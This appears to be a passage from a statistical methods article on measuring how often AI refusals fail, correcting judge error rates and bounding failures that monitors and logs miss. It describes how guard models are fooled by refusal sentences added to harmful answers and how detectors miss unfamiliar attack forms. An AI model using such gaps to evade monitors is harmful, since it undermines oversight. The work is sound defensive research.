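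Annotators disagree for different reasons, which need different remedies. Some disagreements are slips. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026), two annotators labelled 80 responses and agreed on 75. All five disputed responses turned out to contain the harmful content, and in two of them an opening refusal had misled an annotator. Other disagreements come from gaps in knowledge. Wan and colleagues note that an annotator with programming experience can tell whether code would work but may accept a made-up claim about an unfamiliar country. A third expert can settle both kinds of disagreement. When experts still disagree because the policy is unclear, the operator has to clarify the policy or report the rate with the borderline cases counted both ways.

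Pinterest builds these checks into its daily sampling system. Policy experts label a reference set, and a new measurement goes live only if the language model's results are close enough to the majority vote of three human labels. After launch, the company sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers. Dobi and colleagues draw this part with the same sampling probabilities as the main sample, because a judge's error rates may differ for high-risk items.

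Checking a scorer on a set of difficult cases would give the wrong error rates. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, measured one automatic scorer's F1 score on two sets of responses. F1 combines the share of true cases caught with the share of flags that are correct. The score was 0.67 on a set weighted toward hard cases and 0.92 on a balanced one.

### Correcting a rate for label errors

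A judge's errors come in two kinds. It misses some failures, so its sensitivity is below 1. It also flags some turns that are not failures, and the share of those turns that it flags is its false positive rate. If the true rate is $\theta$, the rate that the judge reports is

$$p = \text{Se}\,\theta + \text{FPR}\,(1-\theta),$$

where Se is the sensitivity and FPR the false positive rate. Solving for $\theta$ gives

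$$\theta = \frac{p - \text{FPR}}{\text{Se} - \text{FPR}}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other models. An analyst estimates Se as the share of reference failures that the judge flags, and FPR as the share of reference non-failures that it flags.

The table applies the formula to the invented service, once with attempts as the denominator and once with all turns. The judge's sensitivity is 0.90 in both cases. Its false positive rate is 0.02 among attempts and 0.001 among all turns, because most turns are obviously harmless.

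| | Among 32,000 attempts | Among 10,000,000 turns |
|---|---|---|
| True failures | 4,480 | 4,500 |
| Failures the judge catches | 4,032 | 4,050 |
| Other turns it wrongly flags | 550 | 9,996 |
| Total flagged | 4,582 | 14,046 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 12% | 71% |
| True rate | 14% | 45 per 100,000 |
| Observed rate | 14.3% | 140 per 100,000 |
| Corrected rate | 14% | 45 per 100,000 |

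Among attempts, the 448 missed failures and the 550 false failures nearly cancel by coincidence. With the same judge, the estimated failure rate would be 6.4% if the true rate were 5%, and 28.4% if it were 30%.

Across all turns, the observed failure rate is about three times the true rate, even though the judge wrongly flags only one in a thousand harmless turns. Missed failures can lower the estimate by at most 10%, but false positives can raise it much more because there are over 2,000 harmless turns for every failure. Dobi and colleagues therefore tune their prompts mainly to reduce false positives. They report the uncorrected rate unless the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of it. In the invented service, the false positive rate is 71% of the uncorrected rate.

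False positives in the attempt label can distort the failure rate per attempt even more. Suppose a judge labels attempts across all ten million turns with the same sensitivity of 0.90 and false positive rate of 0.001. It finds 28,800 of the 32,000 attempts but also labels nearly 10,000 harmless requests as attempts. The system rightly answered almost all of those harmless requests, so they count as successful attempts. Even if every outcome label were right, the measured failure rate would be about 36% instead of 14%. The most practical reason to keep the two labels separate is that an analyst can only detect and correct this error by measuring the accuracy of the attempt label on its own.

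### How uncertain error rates widen the interval

Because the operator has to estimate both error rates, their uncertainty carries over into the corrected rate. To a good approximation,

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{\text{Var}(\hat p) + \theta^2\,\text{Var}(\widehat{\text{Se}}) + (1-\theta)^2\,\text{Var}(\widehat{\text{FPR}})}{(\text{Se}-\text{FPR})^2}.$$

Suppose the judge labels 2,000 randomly chosen attempts, and the operator estimates the judge's sensitivity from 100 known failures and its false positive rate from 500 known non-failures. The corrected rate is then 14% plus or minus 2.3 percentage points. Treating the two error rates as exact would give plus or minus 1.7 points, which is too narrow. When a judge is little better than chance, Se is close to FPR, so the denominator is close to zero and the interval becomes very wide.

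Because failures are so rare, $(1-\theta)^2$ is almost 1 and $\theta^2$ is almost 0, so uncertainty in the false positive rate matters most when estimating prevalence. To get prevalence to within 20% of its value, the operator would have to estimate the false positive rate from about 590,000 human-labelled turns. That is more than the 213,000 correct labels that, as calculated earlier, would give the same precision without a judge.

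A better approach is for experts to reread every turn in the sample that the judge flags. This judge would flag only about 80 of the 22,000 sampled turns as failures, and about 22 of those flags would be wrong. About 20 of the wrong flags would be on low-score turns, each of which represents 495 turns in the log, so together they would add about 9,900 false failures to the estimate. Reading the 80 or so flagged conversations would remove all of these. The experts would still need to read a random sample of unflagged turns to estimate how many failures the judge missed.

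Resampling conveniently combines the sources of uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it for a judge that decides whether two peer-review comments make the same point. The judge had caught 61 of 70 true matches and rejected 91 of 94 non-matches. In each of 10,000 rounds, the researchers resampled the papers, drew new values for the two accuracy figures from binomial distributions and applied the correction. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval. An operator could do the same, resampling users instead of papers.

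The resulting intervals can be very wide. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026), a benchmark for authoritarian tendencies in language models, resampled the responses and the judge's validation data together. For one model, the corrected rate on one test was 52%, with an interval from 33% to 100%.

The correction fails when the observed rate is below the false positive rate, because it returns a negative number. Analysts usually replace this with zero, but that zero is not evidence that there were no failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of real conversations with transaction agents in which a language model judge reported no defects but human reviewers confirmed 23, which no formula could have recovered from the judge's output.

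### How accurate judges are

Studies from 2026 found that judges vary widely. Gao tested four judges on 596 responses. Three people had labelled each response, and by majority vote 45% were harmful. The last column of the table, calculated from the other two, shows the success rate that each judge would report for these responses.

| Judge | Harmful responses caught | Flags that were correct | Success rate reported |
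|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 84% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 81% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 94% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 89% | 3% |

The HarmBench classifier was trained for this task. The other three are small general-purpose language models, and Gao did not tune their prompts, so their results are weak evidence of how a frontier model would perform. But those results do show that a judge can be right nearly every time it flags something and still miss most of the harm.

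Gao suggests multiplying a reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. This corrects for false positives but not for missed failures. Precision also depends on how common failures are. The HarmBench classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless responses in Gao's set. If its error rates stayed the same on a set where 14% of attempts succeed, its precision would fall from 84% to about 50%.

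The scoring method matters as well as the model behind it. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six methods, using the same underlying model for the five that need one. On 400 responses that included refusals, the best method agreed with the human labels 92% of the time and had a false positive rate of 5.8%. It splits a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the response on each. A method that asks for a single overall verdict had the lowest F1 score. On the 330 responses from *JailMeter*, none of them outright refusals, the single-verdict method was 85.5% accurate, but only 65% of its flags were correct. Since 257 of the 330 were unsuccessful, a judge that never flagged anything would have been 78% accurate.

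Changing the model that applies the judging prompt can matter even more. Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, kept the prompt fixed and changed the model, and the reported success rate of one attack method ranged from 6% to 88%. The judge models wrongly labelled some refusals and off-topic answers as compliance. Davis and colleagues cut the spread to 12 percentage points by having the model infer the request from the response alone, then compare it with the real request. This method seldom counts a refusal as a success, but it misses some successful attacks because the responses reveal too little of the request.

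Refusal wording misleads judges in the other direction, making harmful responses look harmless. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested nine guard models, which are classifiers that screen requests and responses for harm. They added a sentence of refusal to responses known to be harmful and left the rest of each response unchanged. For the WildGuard classifier, at least one of three such sentences changed the verdict from harmful to harmless on 38% of the 282 responses. Neutral sentences did so on less than 1%.

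The training data probably explain this. WildGuard's contained 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labelled "unharmful". Two guards trained on more varied examples of safe responses changed their verdicts only 5% to 6% of the time, about as often as they did for neutral sentences. Guard models are therefore most likely to miss refusal failures in which the response declines in words and then answers anyway.

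Judges agree on most responses but disagree on many of those that determine the success rate. Wan and colleagues ran eight scoring methods on 1,040 responses from two models. All eight labelled 918 responses unsuccessful and 10 successful. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses that the human labeller counted as successes. The success rate for a single model ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the method. The human labels came from one annotator, so they are a reference point rather than ground truth. The choice of scoring threshold can have a similar effect. On a scale of 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 and above as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, and counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

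The choice of labelling method affects the ranking of models less than it affects their measured success rates, if the models differ enough. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) scored 79 models with a keyword search and with a language model judge. The two methods gave different success rates but similar rankings, with a rank correlation of 0.87. This result is of little help to an operator comparing two versions of one model, because their failure rates may be only a couple of percentage points apart.

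### Errors that differ between model versions

If a judge had the same error rates for two model versions, it would shrink the difference between them but keep its direction. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.02, a true difference of 2 points would appear as about 1.8. The danger comes when the error rates differ. Crayton gives an exact expression for the distortion. For each version, the judge's net bias is

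$$b = \text{FPR}\,(1-\theta) - (1-\text{Se})\,\theta,$$

and the measured difference is wrong by the difference between the two biases.

Suppose the invented service replaces a model that refuses flatly with one that explains its concerns and offers safe alternatives. The true failure rate falls from 14% to 12%. But the judge mistakes some of the longer safe answers for forbidden help, so its false positive rate rises from 0.02 to 0.06. The observed failure rate then rises from 14.3% to 16.1%, and the new model looks worse even though it fails less often. Conversely, if the new model tends to apologise before giving forbidden help, the judge may miss more of its failures and make the model look safer than it is.

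Crayton found such a distortion in a study of whether language models make unsupported claims about nonexistent films, cities and scientists. The scorer's F1 was 0.92 on the balanced set, but its false positive rate there ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six kinds of prompt. Each rate rests on only 20 to 38 negative cases, so the true spread could be much smaller. A comparison on 300 matched cases gives stronger evidence. According to the scorer's labels, one prompt raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points over a neutral prompt. According to the reference labels, the increase was 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. The reference labels came from another language model, so the study measures disagreement between automatic raters more than error against the truth.

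Correcting both versions' results with one set of error rates can still give a misleading comparison. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured how well judges could tell right answers from wrong ones on exam questions. Judges were scored by sensitivity minus false positive rate, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.18 on one model's answers and 0.53 on another's. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. An operator should therefore estimate error rates separately for each model version, and do so on recent traffic, since a judge's accuracy can change as users' behaviour does.

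### Using human labels to correct the judge's total

The Rogan-Gladen correction needs estimates of two error rates and assumes that they hold throughout the data. Prediction-powered inference avoids both requirements. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) developed the method for any problem with a few reliable labels and many machine predictions, and it makes no assumptions about the algorithm that produces the predictions. The judge labels every turn, and people label a random sample of them. The estimate is the judge's overall rate plus a correction, the average of the human label minus the judge's label in that sample. It has the same form as the estimator in the previous section that used the scores of unlabelled turns, with the judge's labels in place of the predicted chances.

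Suppose the invented service has identified its 32,000 attempts, has the judge label them all and has experts label 500. The experts' labels alone would give the failure rate to within 3.0 percentage points. Adding the judge's labels would narrow that to 1.6 points. Experts would have to label about 1,800 attempts to get the same precision without the judge.

For prevalence the same method backfires. The judge's false positives among harmless turns are more common than the failures themselves, so the correction term is noisier than a plain human estimate, with about 2.3 times the variance. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this weakness of the original method. Its estimate is

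$$\hat\theta = \bar y_{\text{human}} + \lambda\left(\bar{\hat y}_{\text{all}} - \bar{\hat y}_{\text{human}}\right),$$

where the three averages are the human labels, the judge's labels on all turns, and the judge's labels on the turns that people also labelled. The analyst chooses $\lambda$ to minimise the variance. At 0 the judge has no influence, and at 1 the formula is the original one. In the invented service the best value for prevalence is about 0.29, and the judge then reduces the variance by about a quarter.

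Fiedler applied PPI++ to judges of language models. In simulations, its 95% intervals contained the true difference between two models close to 95% of the time, even with poor judges. Rogan-Gladen intervals with a shared calibration contained it much less often. However, PPI++ generally needs new human labels for every model, whereas an operator can reuse Rogan-Gladen error rates if it has good evidence that they haven't changed.

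### Several judges and no reference labels

Agreement among several judges can replace reference labels only if the judges make their mistakes independently, which is unlikely for language models with overlapping training data. Chen and colleagues prove that if the errors can be related in any way, the true rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100% given the judges' labels alone. Adding more judges doesn't help, because a shared error looks the same as a correct consensus. In their toxicity data, all three language models missed the same 14% of the toxic responses and flagged the same 4% of the harmless ones.

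Outside evidence about even one judge changes this. If its sensitivity is at least $a$ and its false positive rate at most $c$, and it flags a share $p$ of the turns, then

$$\frac{p - c}{1 - c} \;\le\; \theta \;\le\; \frac{p}{a},$$

with the bounds cut off at 0 and 1. The upper bound assumes that every flag is correct and that the judge misses as many cases as it plausibly could. The lower bound assumes as many false positives as possible and no misses. With several judges, the operator can calculate the bounds for each and keep the range where they overlap.

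In the toxicity data the true rate was 65%. Bounds calculated from the three judge models' labels and measured error rates put it between 50% and 71%, or between 47% and 74% after allowing for uncertainty in those error rates. The best judge, GPT-4, set both limits. Storing only the number of votes for each response, and not which judge gave each vote, would have widened the 50% to 71% range to between 35% and 73%. An operator should therefore store each judge's label separately.

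In the invented service, suppose older tests show only that the judge catches at least 80% of failures and wrongly flags at most 5% of other attempts. Given the observed 14.3%, the failure rate per attempt is then between 9.8% and 17.9%. For prevalence, suppose the operator can be sure only that the false positive rate is at most 0.002, or 200 per 100,000. Given the observed 140 per 100,000, prevalence is then between zero and about 175 per 100,000. The lower bound is zero because false positives alone could account for every flag.

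## Attempts and outcomes that the log does not show

A random sample can reveal failures that every filter missed, as long as the log contains the conversation and a careful reader can recognise what happened in it. For example, *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) sampled comments on an online discussion platform and found that moderation had removed only 4.86% of those that broke widely shared norms in 2016–2017, and 10.54% in 2020. The researchers could find the rest because those comments were still online. A chat operator can't sample a conversation that it never stored, and even a stored conversation may not show what the user wanted or did next.

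### What is missing

Privacy and retention rules prevent analysts from examining some traffic. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days for its API, which other companies' software uses to access its models. These logs can contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs, but approved customers can have their content excluded under arrangements such as zero data retention.

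Anthropic keeps prompts and responses from its most capable models for at least 30 days and then deletes them, unless a safety investigation or the law requires longer storage. Customers who qualify for zero data retention can still have it with earlier models. An earlier model's log may therefore leave out customers who appear in a newer model's log, so a difference between the two models' failure rates could partly reflect a difference in customers.

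These rules are changing. According to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026), businesses objected that the retention rule made it difficult to use the models with sensitive information. Anthropic is now introducing an automated monitoring system that lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud infrastructure they control. OpenAI is testing a system that looks for misuse across related interactions and sends the company only a narrow safety signal, according to *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (Axios, 2026).

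With such systems, an operator might learn how many interactions its monitor flagged but be unable to read them, so it could not measure the monitor's error rates on that traffic. In the invented service, 71% of the judge's flags across all turns were wrong, which the operator could discover only by rereading some of the flagged turns.

An operator that deletes stored traffic after 30 days also has to draw and label its sample within that time, and it can't relabel old turns if it later finds a fault in its judge. At any one time, it can see only part of any misuse that unfolds over several months.

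Nobody examines some of the logged traffic, such as the conversations that Williams and colleagues had to leave out of their ChatGPT study. *Deviant Machines* (2026) borrows a term from criminology, the "dark figure", for AI incidents missing from the public record, and lists several known undercounts. In the runs behind two cases that OpenAI reported, the company's monitors had covered 20% of samples. Anthropic's first scan for a group of four incidents missed one of them.

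Bans and deterrence also remove people from the log. Suppose the invented service bans a group of users who made 6,000 of its 32,000 monthly attempts, nearly all of them crude, and who got forbidden help 300 times. If they stay away, attempts fall to 26,000 and failures to 4,200, so the failure rate per attempt rises from 14% to 16% even though the service gives less forbidden help than before. The log can't show whether the banned users have moved to another service, or how many other people never tried because they expected a refusal. The measured rate describes the people who still use the service under its current safeguards, and it may not hold if the operator loosens those safeguards.

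Other attempts are in the log, but their purpose doesn't show in any one conversation. If the policy forbids some kind of help only when the purpose is harmful, a request with a hidden harmful purpose is still an attempt, but a labeller will call it harmless. A second labeller, and probably an expert, will make the same error, so collecting more labels won't correct it. An operator can find some of these attempts by examining an account's conversations together, if it has kept them, but others leave no trace of their purpose anywhere in the log. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) points out that nobody can list every harmful intention in advance, so the rules given to a monitor are always incomplete.

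The log also ends with the response, so it doesn't show whether a user who got forbidden help ignored it, found that it didn't work, or used it to hurt someone. The operator usually learns of any harm from outside sources, such as the news or the police. Counts of such incidents are hard to interpret. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) finds that they depend on how much people use AI, how often that use causes harm, and how likely anyone is to notice and report the harm. If use doubled and the chance of a report rose by half, the count would triple with no change in harm per use. None of the methods below can measure what happens after the response.

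### Why the estimate comes out too low

An attempt whose purpose is hard to see is less likely to trigger a filter or a refusal, so it is more likely to succeed. For the same reason, the operator's detectors and labellers are more likely to miss it. The operator therefore counts a smaller share of the successful attempts than of the unsuccessful ones, which makes the estimated failure rate too low. The estimate would still be right if the missing attempts were a random subset of all attempts.

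Suppose that, besides its 32,000 recognisable attempts, the invented service receives 4,000 whose purpose nobody can see from the conversation, and that it helps with 80% of those 4,000. It then fails on 7,700 of 36,000 attempts, or 21%. The operator still measures 14%, and a larger sample would make it more confident in that incorrect figure.

Gaps caused by retention rules don't bias the estimate in a predictable direction. Customers ask for zero data retention for many reasons, most of which have little to do with whether forbidden requests succeed. Their traffic may still differ from other customers' traffic, for example by including longer or more technical tasks.

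### Worst-case bounds

If a share $u$ of attempts lies outside the log, the overall failure rate is

$$f = (1-u)\,f_{\text{logged}} + u\,f_{\text{missing}}.$$

The economist Charles Manski is known for an approach in which the analyst lets the unknown quantity, here the failure rate among unlogged attempts, take every possible value and reports the resulting range. If 20% of attempts lie outside the log and 14% of the logged ones fail, the overall failure rate is between 11.2%, if none of the unlogged attempts fail, and 31.2%, if all of them do.

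This range assumes only that the operator knows the logged rate and the missing share. Even if the logged rate is known exactly, the range is as wide as the missing share, so labelling more turns can't narrow it below 20 percentage points. Uncertainty in the logged rate widens it further. The sample of 22,000 turns gave an interval of about 9% to 19% for that rate, so the range runs from 7.2% to 35.2%.

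The missing share is also hard to know, because an operator can count the API calls made by customers whose content it doesn't keep but can't tell how many of those calls were attempts. If the share is between 10% and 30%, the overall rate could be anywhere from 9.8% to 39.8%, even with the logged rate fixed at 14%.

Extra assumptions narrow the range. If refusals fail at least as often on missing attempts as on logged ones, the lower limit rises from 11.2% to 14%. If they also fail at most three times as often on missing attempts, the upper limit drops from 31.2% to 19.6%.

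Worst-case bounds on prevalence are nearly useless because the upper bound counts every missing turn as a failure. If 20% of all turns are missing, prevalence could range from 36 to about 20,000 failures per 100,000 turns.

*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a purely theoretical paper on content moderation by three Meta employees, derives one-sided bounds from records that a platform already holds. One of the bounds uses user reports. If a user reports a post that the system left up, and the platform then removes it on the same evidence and under the same policy, the platform has confirmed a miss. The number of confirmed misses is a minimum for the total, even if few users report posts and the count is far below the total.

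Let $T$ be the number of violations that the system caught, $C$ the number of confirmed misses, and $\delta$ the largest share of those misses that might not be genuine. Then

$$\text{sensitivity} \le \frac{T}{T + (1-\delta)\,C}.$$

In the paper's example, a platform has removed a million items and confirmed 140,000 misses. Even if every removal was correct, its sensitivity is at most 87.7%, so it can't have met a target of 95%.

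A chat operator could apply this to failures that outsiders report. Suppose the invented service's detectors have found 3,000 failures and outside researchers report 400 others, up to 5% of which may not be genuine. The detectors have found at most 3,000 of 3,380 failures, or 89%. The 3,000 must include failures found by any route, because leaving some out would make this ceiling too low. For a chat service, the true share is probably well below the ceiling, because people who wanted forbidden help and got it have little reason to report it. An operator that receives no reports has therefore learned almost nothing about how many failures it missed.

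### Estimating a total from two detectors

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two incomplete searches to estimate how much both of them missed. In *The Undiscovered*, Geer (2015) explains it with frogs in a pond. A biologist catches 41 frogs, marks them, and releases them. A week later she catches 62, of which 6 have marks. About a tenth of the second catch is marked, so the 41 marked frogs should be about a tenth of the pond's population. Using the exact fraction, 6/62, gives an estimate of about 424 frogs, which a standard correction for small samples reduces to 377.

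For refusal failures, the two catches can be the lists from two detectors. Suppose detector A finds 300 failures, detector B finds 100, and 30 appear on both lists.

| | B finds it | B misses it |
|---|---|---|
| A finds it | 30 | 270 |
| A misses it | 70 | Unknown |

B found 30 of A's 300 failures, or 10%. If B also found 10% of the failures that A missed, then the 100 failures B found are 10% of the total, so the total is 1,000. Together the two detectors found 370 different failures, so both missed the other 630.

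That calculation assumes that the detectors find failures independently. In practice, a blatant failure is easy for both to find and a subtle one is hard for both. The odds ratio measures this dependence. It is the odds that B finds a failure that A found, divided by the odds that B finds one that A missed. If it is 3, the number that both missed is

$$3 \times \frac{270 \times 70}{30} = 1{,}890,$$

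and the total is about 2,260. With an odds ratio of 10, the total would be about 6,700. The three known cells of the table are the same in every case, so they can't reveal which ratio is right. The usual 95% interval doesn't reflect this uncertainty either. With the small-sample correction and independence assumed, it runs from about 710 to 1,250.

AI detectors are unlikely to make independent errors. In the toxicity data from Chen and colleagues, 14% of the toxic responses escaped all three language models. If the models' errors had been independent, about 4.5% would have escaped all three.

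For this reason, researchers often treat the method's result as a minimum. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) recounts how Lawrence and Giles estimated the size of the web in 1998 from the overlap between search engines, and called the estimate a lower bound. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) applied the method to two automated classifiers that searched 2,000 prediction markets for a particular kind. One found 49, the other found 56, and 30 were on both lists, which gives an estimate of about 91 such markets in total. Dependence between the classifiers would bias this estimate downward, so the study used it only to diagnose how they were failing.

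Sorting failures by how easy they are to find, and estimating each group separately, can reduce the bias. Geer reports that a 1993 study of software design reviews recommended this, as long as each group has some faults that more than one reviewer found. Suppose A finds 250 blatant failures and B finds 50, with 28 in common, which implies a total of about 446. Suppose each also finds 50 subtle failures, with 2 in common, which implies 1,250. The combined estimate is about 1,700, compared with 1,000 without sorting. If A and B had only one subtle failure in common instead of two, the combined estimate would be about 2,900.

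A better remedy is to make one of the searches a random sample. If detector B were a random tenth of the log, correctly labelled, it would find a tenth of A's failures and a tenth of the others, and 1,000 would be a sound estimate. *A Capture-Recapture Approach to Enhance Treatment Effect Evaluation in an Observational Cohort* (2024) tested such a design by estimating the average of a medical outcome in a simulation of 1,000 people. The true average was 5.02. An unrepresentative set of records gave an average of 4.53, and a 10% random sample gave 5.04. Combining the two gave more precise estimates than the random sample alone. For the invented service, however, a 10% sample would require labelling a million turns.

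Capture-recapture can't account for a failure that neither detector could have found. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which applies the method to deaths in Gaza, calls this the fundamental problem, since the data include only people who appear on at least one list. The estimates of 1,000 and 2,260 therefore both leave out conversations that the operator never stored and attempts whose purpose the log doesn't show.

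Security researchers have used the method. *Fishing for phishes* (2007) compared two reports of phishing sites, which imitate real websites to steal passwords, over 80 days. It estimated that the reports had captured about 40% of scams but about 80% of the blocks of internet addresses they used. Coverage depended on what was counted, and an operator could likewise get different estimates for turns and for users. Geer proposed using the method to estimate how many security flaws in a product remain undiscovered, but knew of nobody who had done so. Agarwal and colleagues considered applying it to audits and appeals in content moderation, but rejected it because an obviously wrong removal is likely to turn up in both.

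No one appears to have published an estimate of this kind for refusal failures. The closest example in AI monitoring is OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents. IT Brief UK, a technology news site, reported in March 2026 that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, as well as others. Because the monitor caught everything on the employees' list, capture-recapture would imply that it had missed nothing. However, the same overlap could arise if employees noticed only the most conspicuous cases, which the monitor was also most likely to catch.

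### Planting known test conversations

An operator can test its detectors directly by adding conversations that it knows contain refusal failures. These should go through the same filters, judges and reviewers as real traffic, and the reviewers shouldn't know which conversations are tests. The operator keeps a private list of the tests so that it can remove them from the final count.

Suppose the invented service plants 200 such conversations and its detectors find 160, or 80%. If they also find 3,000 real failures, the estimated total is 3,000 / 0.8, or 3,750 real failures. The 95% interval is about 3,500 to 4,100, allowing for chance in how many planted conversations the detectors find.

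This assumes that real failures are as easy to find as planted ones. But staff can plant only the forms of failure they know about, and they probably built the detectors to find the same forms. Suppose a third of real failures take unfamiliar forms and the detectors find only 20% of these. The detectors would then find 60% of real failures overall, so the true total would be 5,000, well outside the interval.

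Two tests of security tools illustrate the problem. *NovaFabric* (2026) reports that a tool for removing passwords and similar secrets from the records of AI agents caught all 14 that the researchers planted. Because they had shaped the secrets to match the tool's own rules, they caution that the result doesn't show how many real secrets those rules cover. In *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (2026), the researchers built each test case from a keyword in the detection rule it was meant to trigger. They call the measurement self-referential and use it only to check that their software runs.

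Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, show how much a detector's catch rate can depend on whether it has been given similar examples. They tested a detector that compares each prompt with 1,600 reference examples. On one model, it caught 0.2% of the prompts in one family of attacks. When they replaced 200 of the reference examples with attacks of the same form, none taken from the test prompts, it caught 100%. Replacing 200 with ordinary harmful prompts instead left the catch rate at 0.2%. An operator who tested its detector by planting only attacks of that form would conclude that it caught either everything or almost nothing, depending on whether the developers had seen similar examples.

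To get a more realistic figure, an operator can have a separate team write some of the tests and hide them from the people who build the detectors. It should also report the detection rate for each form, since an average depends on how many tests of each form the team wrote. The tests will still leave out forms that nobody has thought of. Pramod and colleagues similarly say that results on their benchmark of about 6,200 transcripts probably overestimate real safety, because real adversaries can be more inventive.

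OpenAI has done something close to planting with its monitor for coding agents. According to IT Brief UK, the monitor raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in five months, many of them caused by staff deliberately testing the system. Calculating a detection rate would also require the number of staff tests that raised no alert. No operator seems to have published a count of refusal failures adjusted using planted conversations, and there seems to be no such adjustment in content moderation either.

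### Reweighting the logged traffic

When an operator can't read some of its traffic but knows roughly what it consists of, it can give more weight to the logged attempts that resemble it. If $m_g$ is the share of missing attempts in group $g$ and $f_g$ is the failure rate among logged attempts in that group, the estimated rate for the missing traffic is

$$\hat f_{\text{missing}} = \sum_g m_g f_g.$$

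Suppose that 75% of the logged attempts come from short conversations, where 10% fail, and 25% from long ones, where 26% fail. The logged failure rate is then 14%. If 75% of the missing attempts come from long conversations, their estimated failure rate is 22%. If 20% of all attempts are missing, the estimated overall rate is 15.6%.

Reweighting assumes that, within each group, refusals fail as often on missing attempts as on logged ones. The operator can't test that without reading the missing conversations. If refusals fail on 40% of the missing attempts in long conversations instead of 26%, the overall rate is 17.7%. Reweighting therefore works better for attempts that are missing because customers opted out of storage for privacy reasons than for attempts that are missing because their purpose is hard to see, since how hard the purpose is to see also affects whether an attempt succeeds.

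The operator also needs to know how the missing attempts divide between the groups. Billing records might show how long the missing conversations were, but not which of them contained attempts. A classifier that runs without storing any text could estimate the division, but its error rates may be different on the missing traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues set their detector's threshold to wrongly flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated set. On harmless prompts from real users, it flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. Thresholds set on one collection of real-user prompts carried over better to another, though not exactly, so an operator should check its classifier on logged traffic from similar customers.

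No operator seems to have published a failure rate reweighted to cover traffic that it doesn't keep, and apparently no one has done anything comparable in content moderation or security. A customer with zero data retention could help test such reweighting by labelling a random sample of its own conversations and sending the operator only the counts.

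## Using failures and controls when the number of attempts is unknown

An operator can sometimes compare a new safeguard with an old one without knowing how many attempts there were. To do this, it compares the failures it has detected with a second set of detected events, called controls. If it chooses the controls well, the number of attempts cancels out of the result.

Failure counts alone don't allow this comparison. Suppose the invented service adds a filter for requests to write fraud scripts. The service detected 160 such refusal failures in the month before the change and 40 in the month after. The filter may have prevented 75% of the failures, but the count would also have dropped if fewer people had asked for fraud scripts or if the detectors had missed more failures. Public records of AI failures have the same limitation. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of disclosed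 failures of AI agents, warns that its counts can't be used to measure how well any safeguard works, partly because people seldom report the safeguards that held. For 390 of its 487 records, the source doesn't mention how the safeguards performed.

### Cases and controls

In a case-control study, researchers start with people who have a disease, the cases, and choose a comparison group, the controls. They then find out how many people in each group had some earlier exposure, such as smoking or a vaccine. From these counts they calculate an odds ratio, which is the odds that a case had the exposure divided by the odds that a control did. They don't need to count the whole population, but the exposure has to be about as common among the controls as it was among the people who could have become cases.

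One way to choose those controls is the test-negative design, which researchers have used widely to study influenza and COVID-19 vaccines. It enrols people who seek care with the same symptoms and are tested for the disease. Those who test positive are the cases, and those who test negative, who are ill with something else, are the controls. Vaccine effectiveness, the share of illness that the vaccine prevents, is then 1 minus the odds ratio. Vaccinated people may also be quicker to see a doctor, so comparing patients with the general public could make a good vaccine look poor. The test-negative design addresses this problem by including only people who sought care, all of whom did so before they knew what they had.

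In *Evaluating the Test-Negative Design for COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness Using Randomized Trial Data* (2025), Andrews, Halloran and colleagues built studies of this kind from the records of five randomised trials. The table shows their counts for the Moderna vaccine trial.

| | Vaccinated | Unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Tested positive (cases) | 46 | 682 |
| Tested negative (controls) | 866 | 959 |

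The odds of vaccination are 46 to 682 among the cases and 866 to 959 among the controls. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 0.075, or an effectiveness of 92.5%. The trial's own estimate, from following everyone who had received the vaccine or a placebo, was 93.2%.

### Which unknowns cancel

Let $N_1$ and $N_0$ be the numbers of vaccinated and unvaccinated people, and $r_1$ and $r_0$ their risks of getting the disease. Let $s$ be the risk of another illness with the same symptoms, and $t_1$ and $t_0$ the chances that an ill person in each group gets tested. The odds ratio is

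$$\frac{N_1 r_1 t_1 \,/\, N_0 r_0 t_0}{N_1 s\, t_1 \,/\, N_0 s\, t_0} = \frac{r_1}{r_0}.$$

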